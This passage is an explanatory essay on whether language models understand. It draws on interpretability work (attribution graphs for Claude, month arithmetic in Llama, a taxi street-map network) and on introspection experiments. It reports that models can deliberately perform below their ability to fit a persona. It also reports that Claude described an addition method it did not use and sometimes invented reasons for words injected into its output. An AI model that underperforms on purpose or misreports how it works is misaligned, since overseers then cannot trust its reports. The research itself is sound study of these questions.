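Asking a model whether it understands something is unreliable, because an LLM can write in the voice of almost anyone. In the Turing test, GPT-4.5 played a 19-year-old, so anything it wrote about its weekend was fiction. The helpful assistant that most users meet is also a character, as Chiang points out, and another prompt could have the same network play a machine that denies understanding anything.

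*Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* explains that a model might write that it is in pain because it is, or because it learned from human text what people in pain write. The same applies to a model that writes "I understand". Its training text contains many examples of people saying this, and the sentence would be in character for a helpful assistant whether or not it was true.

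According to *Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities*, models can also perform below their ability to fit the persona they are simulating, so a wrong answer may reflect what the character is supposed to know rather than what the model can do. But a persona can't give a model abilities it lacks. Playing a brilliant mathematician, for example, isn't enough to prove the Unique Games Conjecture.

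Researchers can study a model's choices instead of relying on its self-reports. In the experiment on pain and pleasure, models picked a number from 1 to 3 and received that many points, but the prompt said that picking 3 would also cause pain. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Command R+ mostly picked 3 when the stated pain was mild, but stopped doing so once it passed a certain intensity. This doesn't show that they felt anything, since a model playing a character who expected pain would choose the same way. The researchers conclude that some models may represent in detail how pain motivates people, which is closer to a claim about understanding pain than about feeling it. Researchers can also compare what a model says about itself with its internal states.

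### Controls from research on animals and infants

Scientists who study animals and babies can't rely on self-reports either. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell calls AI a form of "alien intelligence" and argues that we lack adequate ways to measure it. She recommends adapting the methods psychologists use to study babies and animals, and cites as a warning a horse that seemed to do arithmetic.

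Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out his answers with a hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans did badly when the questioner didn't know the answer or stood out of sight. Hans had been getting answers right by watching for tiny movements that people made when he reached the right number, a skill that was difficult to learn but didn't involve arithmetic.

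Experiments with infants have had similar problems. Kiley Hamlin and colleagues reported in 2007 that babies prefer a character who helps a climber up a hill to one who pushes it down. Damian Scarf and colleagues later noticed that the climber bounced at the top after being helped. When they made it bounce at the bottom instead, babies preferred the character who had pushed it down.

Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, ask for the same care with LLMs. They credit Kosinski with testing some simpler explanations, and want researchers to test others, such as learned associations, and to build a case from several kinds of evidence. Researchers on LLMs can borrow these controls, and some already have:

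- Keep the hypothesis from whoever writes or runs the test. Kosinski's assistant didn't know what he hoped to find.
- Include cases in which the suspected shortcut gives the wrong answer, as the true-belief stories do for a model that always repeats the label.
- Change one detail at a time. Pi and colleagues' last two hints are almost identical, but one gives the character the knowledge she needs and the other doesn't.
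- Write new questions, since a model may have read the old ones.
- Add a task that has the same structure but doesn't need the ability in question, like the story about an old photograph.
- Take away the supposed cause and see whether the behaviour goes too. When the points game threatened no pain and offered no pleasure, all nine models picked 3 every time.

Researchers can reset an LLM, unlike a human or animal subject, and ask it the same question a thousand times without earlier attempts affecting its answers. But controls like these only rule out shortcuts that somebody has thought of. Researchers can also record everything that happens inside an LLM while it answers, which nobody could do with the horse Clever Hans.

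## What a model's internal mechanisms can show

Recording what happens inside an LLM is easy, but the record is an enormous list of unlabelled numbers. Keller and Eisenmann describe this difficulty using the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of explanation: the problem a system solves, the procedure it follows, and the physical parts that carry it out. Engineers understand an LLM's hardware very well and choose its training objective, but they don't know the procedure because they didn't write it.

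Several arguments about understanding depend on how a system produces its answers. Block's table of stored conversations could give the same answers as a system with a model of its subject, and the two would differ only in how they produced them. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study the numbers inside a language model to try to work out how it produces its answers.

### Features, steering and circuits

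The obvious things to label would be the artificial neurons, the units that make up a network's layers. But most of them respond to several unrelated things, apparently because a model has more concepts to represent than it has neurons. Researchers have had more success with directions. The vector that a model passes from layer to layer marks a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and moving the point in a certain direction can make a concept more strongly present. Such a direction is a feature. If $h$ is the vector and $d$ is a direction of length 1, the feature's strength is roughly

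$$h \cdot d$$

A space with 1,600 dimensions can hold only 1,600 directions at right angles to one another. Models represent more features than that by letting features overlap, which researchers call superposition. Overlapping features interfere with one another. If two features are 48° apart, a vector that contains one at full strength also appears to contain the other at about two thirds strength, because the cosine of 48° is 0.67.

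To find out whether a feature affects the output, researchers can add more of it while the model is running:

$$h' = h + \alpha d$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how much they add. They call this steering. In 2024 researchers found a feature that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in pictures and in text in several languages. When they turned it up, the model became fixated on the bridge, as Queloz and Beckmann recount. Turning up a pattern that merely accompanied talk of the bridge would not have had this effect.

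A circuit links such parts into a procedure. To trace circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, drew diagrams that they call attribution graphs:

1. They trained a second network to imitate the model's neurons, using 30 million features of which only a few are active at a time.
2. For a given prompt, they calculated how much each active feature contributed to activating later features and to the output token.
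3. They removed whatever contributed little, and grouped similar features by hand under labels such as "Texas".
4. They went back to the original model, suppressed or added a group of features, and checked whether the effects matched the graph.

They needed this check because the graph describes the imitation, which doesn't match the original exactly. Claude completes the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for naming a capital. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". A model that had only stored the sentence about Dallas would have no Texas step to replace. But the graph also contains a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the model was using a shortcut alongside the two-step reasoning.

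Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude for a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before Claude began the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active on the line break. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", Claude wrote a different line that ended in "habit". Here the model had prepared the last word before it produced the ones leading up to it, even though, as Chiang rightly says, an LLM produces one word at a time. The researchers found such planned words in about half of the poems they examined.

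### A disease that the prompt doesn't name

A medical example bears more directly on understanding. The researchers described a 32-year-old woman, 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly abnormal liver tests. They asked Claude which one other symptom to check for. Claude's answer was visual disturbances, and its next most likely answer was protein in the urine. Both are signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt didn't mention.

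The attribution graph shows that Claude reached this answer through a group of features for preeclampsia, rather than going straight from the words in the prompt to words that often appear near them in medical texts. The patient's symptoms activated this group, with pregnancy contributing most and blood pressure next, and the group activated features for further signs of the disease. Features for gallbladder and bile-duct disorders were also active, but more weakly. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, Claude's leading answer changed to decreased appetite, a common symptom of those other disorders.

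The doctor in the reintroduction argument lacked this kind of evidence about how the model reached its advice. The changed answer is especially informative because it was sensible advice for the competing diagnosis. If suppressing the features had simply damaged the model, it would probably have produced nonsense.

A sceptic can still object that Claude only chained two associations together. A student who had memorised a list of diseases and their symptoms would take the same route without knowing how preeclampsia affects vision. I think this objection is fair. The graph supports the claim that Claude connected the symptoms through a disease, which is more than parroting, but it doesn't show that Claude has a model of how the disease works.

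Lindsey and colleagues also describe a less clear case. For a man with fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles, Claude suggested asking about chest pain. That is a good question for telling heart failure from a blocked artery, but the symptoms contributed only weakly to the model's features for a blocked artery. The researchers couldn't tell whether Claude had chosen the question because it would distinguish the two conditions. They warn against trusting medical answers on the basis of such graphs without a human expert.

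### Adding with an estimate and a last digit

Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths. One uses the numbers' rough sizes to estimate a sum near 92. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95, the correct answer.

When the researchers asked how it got the answer, Claude said that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. They traced the answer again in this longer conversation and found the same two paths, with no carrying, so Claude had described a valid method that it didn't use. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model separately learned to do sums and to explain them, and that it learned the explanation from human text.

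The feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 is also active in unexpected places, such as a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year. The first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers swapped in the feature for adding two numbers that end in 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. The model was therefore using part of its arithmetic to work out the year, although the text contained no explicit sum.

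Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found a more striking case of reuse in Llama-3.1-8B, an LLM from Meta. Asked a question such as "what month is six months after August?", Llama treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 into February. It doesn't find the answer by moving six places round a circle, even though it arranges months on one, as the small network that learned modular addition did with numbers. Llama uses the same 28 neurons in one layer, about 0.2% of that layer's neurons, for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary sums.

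| What the researchers did | What happened |
|---|---|
| Copied the internal state for "6 + 8" into a question about months | The model answered "February" about as reliably as it normally answers such questions |
| Copied the state for "six months after August" into an ordinary sum | The model often answered 14, and sometimes 114 |
| Switched off the 28 neurons | Accuracy on ordinary sums fell from 95% to 24% |
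| Switched off all the other neurons in that layer | Accuracy on ordinary sums fell from 95% to 86% |

The 28 neurons use circles with 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 positions, which suit decimal numbers. On the circle with 5 positions, 14 is in the same place as 4, 9 and 19, but the circle with 20 positions separates it from all three.

The experiments also examined Llama's wrong answers to questions like "what month is twenty months after October?" In 63% of the tests on these failures, Llama had computed the right sum (30 in this example) but failed to convert it to the right month (June). An examiner who saw only the answer could reasonably suspect that the model couldn't add. Feucht and colleagues didn't work out how Llama converts the sum to a month, and they studied only one model and only questions that count forwards.

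People sometimes answer questions about months by numbering the months and adding, so using ordinary addition for such questions is not evidence that a system fails to understand them. On a model-based account of understanding, Llama's reuse of one mechanism for four kinds of question counts in its favour, because that mechanism, unlike a separate store of answers for each kind, has captured something the questions have in common.

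### The taxi and its map

Researchers with access to the same weights can still disagree about a model. In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained small GPT-2-style networks on taxi routes through Manhattan, each written as a starting point, a destination and a series of turns such as "N" or "SW". Their most accurate network, trained on random routes, chose a legal next turn 99% of the time. But when they reconstructed the street map implied by its outputs, the map was tangled and included physically impossible roads. The network also did much worse when they forced it to turn away from its destination three quarters of the time. They concluded that it was "very far from recovering the true street map of New York City".

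In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) looked inside the same network and found a map. They averaged the network's internal vectors over many visits to each intersection to get a direction that represented it. Using these directions, they could read the taxi's position correctly at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of the intersections.

Reading a position from the numbers doesn't prove that the network uses it, so the researchers also edited the position. For a taxi one move from its destination, they subtracted the feature for its real intersection and added the feature for another that was also one move away, but in a different direction. In 93% of 200 tests, the network chose the turn that would have been right from the new place. When they added the feature for a random intersection, this happened only 8% of the time. The network also had a kind of compass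 pointing towards the destination. Without it, the taxi still made legal turns but had great trouble reaching distant places.

The evidence for the streets is good but less complete. The researchers gave the network an intersection and a turn, then checked which intersection's feature grew most. The correct next intersection's feature grew most for 76.6% of streets and was among the top five for 93.3%.

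The network can contain a map and still send the taxi the wrong way, because its representations of intersections interfere with one another. It fits more than 4,500 intersections into a small part of its internal space, where each is on average only 48° from its nearest neighbour. On familiar journeys, the signal for the taxi's true position is strong enough to stand out. The typical journey in the harder tests began 32 moves from its destination, compared with 9 in training. When the taxi was still far from the end of a long journey, the signal weakened and the interference grew, so the network sometimes acted as if the taxi were somewhere else. This often did no harm, because intersections with the same legal turns have similar features, so a turn chosen for the wrong intersection could still be legal.

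The researchers tested their explanation by strengthening the correct position after every move. The share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the share of rides with forced detours that reached their destination rose from 63.1% to 71.9%. These gains support the explanation, but more than a quarter of the detour rides still failed, and the method required the researchers to already know where the taxi was.

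Vafa's team was right about some of the other networks. In one trained on the shortest routes instead of random ones, Beckmann and colleagues could read the position reliably for only 12.7% of intersections. This also makes their main result more convincing, because their method doesn't find a good map in every network.

A passenger would still be right not to trust the taxi. On an ability-based account, the taxi understands Manhattan only to the extent that it can get around, and it fails on many unfamiliar routes. On a model-based account, it understands the city fairly well even though it gets lost. The programs LOOK-UP and EQUATION received the same two verdicts, but here both apply to a single system.

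### Understanding as sound circuitry

Queloz and Beckmann propose a definition of AI understanding that takes both the map and the driving into account. In any particular case, a model understands the task if what they call "sound circuitry" produces its answer. By this they mean features, connections and circuits that match the parts of a subject relevant to the task, and that use this match to get correct results. The definition sets four conditions, and each can fail separately:

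- The circuitry must be *present*. One network seemed to judge film reviews well, but it relied on actors' names that happened to go with good or bad reviews in its training data.
- The case must *recruit* it. Some of the arithmetic mechanisms in Llama models work only for a limited range of numbers and stay inactive outside it.
- The model must *apply it correctly*. The taxi network fails here when it uses a good map from the wrong position.
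- It must be *in control* of the output. One model has a circuit that checks whether an argument is logically valid, but other mechanisms can outweigh it when the premises are silly, as in "All apples are vegetations".

They then separate two measures that a test score combines. *Depth* is how accurate and general the circuitry is. *Hold* is how reliably the model applies it and lets it determine the output. The taxi network has considerable depth, but its hold is weak on unfamiliar routes. A network that always followed a crude map would have little depth and a strong hold, and might get the same score. The two networks would need different repairs, since only the second would have to relearn its map.

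Weak hold could explain why models fail the car wash question. Wu and colleagues found models that could state the relevant fact but still answered as if they didn't know it. Nobody has traced the cause inside those models, so this explanation is only a plausible guess. Queloz and Beckmann make a similar point about potemkin understanding. When GPT-4o explains a rhyme scheme and then breaks it, the failed poem doesn't show whether the right circuitry is missing, inactive, misapplied or overruled.

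They compare an LLM to a jury whose members change every day. Each new group reads the notes that earlier groups left on a table and adds its own, some expert and some careless. The jury eventually gives one verdict, though no juror understood the whole case. They call this polyphony and argue that it leads people to make two mistakes about mechanisms.

The *localisation fallacy* is to find the circuit that performs a task in some cases, notice that it is inactive in others, and conclude that the model doesn't understand those other cases. A different circuit may perform the task there. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports 20 searches of GPT-2 for a set of connections that could perform a task alone. The searches found several such sets with little overlap, and no single connection was indispensable. The brain has a similar property, which neuroscientists call degeneracy. Different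 neural pathways can support the same ability, so a person may keep the ability after losing one of them. Having several mechanisms for one task therefore doesn't by itself distinguish LLMs from people.

The *heuristic exclusion fallacy* is concluding that a model doesn't understand because it uses a rule of thumb. Claude adds 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate of the sum with a separate calculation of the last digit. Neither is enough alone, so someone who had discovered only one of them would have underestimated the model.

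This second argument needs care, because almost any bag of tricks could be defended as a coalition. Claude's combination has a definite test, since it works only if the estimate is less than 5 away from the true sum. An estimate of 89 would have led to the answer 85, because 89 is closer to 85 than to 95. The method's soundness therefore depends on how accurate Claude's estimates are across the sums it is likely to meet, which a single graph can't show. Queloz and Beckmann can accept this, since they treat soundness as a matter of degree and relative to a range of cases.

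Freeborn calls a similar unevenness "fractured understanding". He holds that understanding comes in degrees, and that a system understands a subject better when its internal model captures more of the subject's structure in compact form. He argues that neural networks fall short of the scientific ideal because their internal variables don't line up with the natural variables of the subject, they don't explicitly reduce the subject to simpler principles, and they tend to rely on many locally reliable pieces instead of a few general ones.

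Claude's addition fits this description quite well. Llama's 28 neurons fit the last part less well, since a single mechanism serves several subjects, and it contains circles where one might expect columns of digits. Freeborn's argument is about neural networks in general. He says that applying it to LLMs would require asking whether they understand language and then, separately, whether this gives them an understanding of the world.

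Queloz and Beckmann dislike the word "fractured" because it suggests that something whole has broken, whereas many mechanisms working together can make a system more accurate and harder to disable. This seems to me mostly a difference of emphasis, as both accounts predict that a model may do very well on one question and badly on a similar one. The larger question is whether either account describes understanding or only a good reason to trust an answer. Queloz and Beckmann designed their definition to guide trust, and someone who thinks understanding requires experience could use it for that purpose while denying that the model understands anything.

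### Asking a model about its own states

Claude's false account of how it adds numbers shows that a model's explanation can be disconnected from its mechanism. Anthropic's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025) tests whether this is always so. The researchers recorded a model's internal response to a word such as "bread", subtracted its average response to other words, and used the difference as a vector for the concept. They told the model that they might inject a thought into it, added the vector on some trials, and asked whether it noticed anything.

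Claude Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time when the researchers used the best layer and strength. The standard Claude models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. On successful trials, Opus reported an injected thought before it had written anything related to the concept, so it couldn't have worked this out from its own text. When the researchers injected the same vectors during unrelated questions to which the answer was no, the model didn't start answering yes.

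Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the study, had the best results, but among the other models there was no strong link between capability and success. Models that had only been pretrained did no better than chance, so later training also matters.

In another experiment, the researchers inserted the word "bread" into the model's response where it made no sense, then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model normally said the word was an accident. If they had also injected the concept of bread into its earlier processing, it tended to say it had meant the word, and sometimes invented a reason. This suggests that the model's answer depends on some record of what it was about to say. It also shows how easily a model can give a false explanation even when it is responding to a real internal state.

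The study requires a model's report about its internal state to be accurate and to depend on that state through an internal route rather than through the model's own text. The model must also represent the state *as* its own before reporting it. The study acknowledges that it didn't demonstrate this last requirement directly.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) later reproduced the basic effect in two models that anyone can download, Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3. They detected injections at moderate rates, with no false alarms, under several wordings of the question. The version of Gemma that had only been pretrained claimed to detect an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there had been one. In a third model, whose developers had released copies from each stage of training, the ability appeared when they trained it to prefer some responses over others. Adding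 one trained vector to a model raised detection by 75 percentage points on new concepts, without more false alarms. A model that scores low may therefore have the ability even though nobody has brought it out.

Models don't seem to need to be large either. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) reports that a model with only 7 billion weights, after training on the task, identified an injected thought about volcanoes, a concept not included in that training. The results can also depend heavily on the prompt. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), a Llama model's accuracy was 75.2% without background information and 37.9% after it read a document about introspection, while the same document helped a Qwen model.

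The main challenge comes from Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel's *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), which points out that in Anthropic's experiment, "someone altered my activations" and "my current state is unusual" were true on exactly the same trials. A model that detected only that something was odd would have got the same score. To separate the two, they added trials in which a strange prompt pushed the model towards a concept without anyone altering its activations. On these trials too, four open models often reported that someone had altered their activations, even when instructed to distinguish the two cases. Singh and colleagues couldn't run the test on the original Claude models because they had no means of altering them.

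The circuit described in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* seems to me to fit the paper's interpretation. By default, a set of "gate" features makes the model answer no. Other features respond to many kinds of disturbance and switch the gates off. Naming the concept depends on largely separate mechanisms in later layers. One would expect this structure if one mechanism detected unusual states and another produced a guess about their cause.

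Whether such an alarm counts as introspection depends on how strictly the term is defined. Singh and colleagues imagine a program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever its internal activity exceeds a threshold. It would detect its own state internally and report it accurately, but it would not be aware that it had a state. They also note that people often make up explanations of their own behaviour. This is a reason to keep introspection separate from the question of understanding, since people can add without being able to describe what their neurons do.

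### How far the evidence reaches

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are successes. They say that even in those cases they captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. The graphs also don't show how the model selects which earlier tokens to attend to, because the imitation copies those selections from the original.

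Most of the detailed evidence comes from models that were small or old by late 2026. Nobody has traced the procedure behind the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. Each graph in the diagnosis and addition cases explains the choice of one token, and a long proof contains many thousands of tokens. Queloz and Beckmann reply that small models show what this kind of network can learn, and that larger ones, if anything, tend to generalise better. But a larger model might also have more shortcuts, and even if it could have formed a sound procedure, it may not have used one. For larger models, Queloz and Beckmann recommend combining whatever internal evidence exists with tests on new cases and changed wording.

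Better tools might remove these limits, but someone could still deny that any mechanism could amount to real understanding. Searle could accept every result about the preeclampsia features and say that the features are only more symbols, which the researchers have labelled in English. The suppression experiment shows that the label predicts what the model will do. For a functionalist, that is a large part of what makes the feature about the disease, while Searle would say that the meaning is in the researchers' heads.

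The taxi network has the same problem as a model trained on the libraries of a mirror-image Earth. A mirror image of Manhattan, with "E" and "W" swapped, could have produced exactly the same network, so the weights don't show which of the two cities it maps. Queloz and Beckmann's definition allows for this because it requires an independently supported interpretation of the internal states. Here, that support would have to come from outside the network, from the history of its training data.
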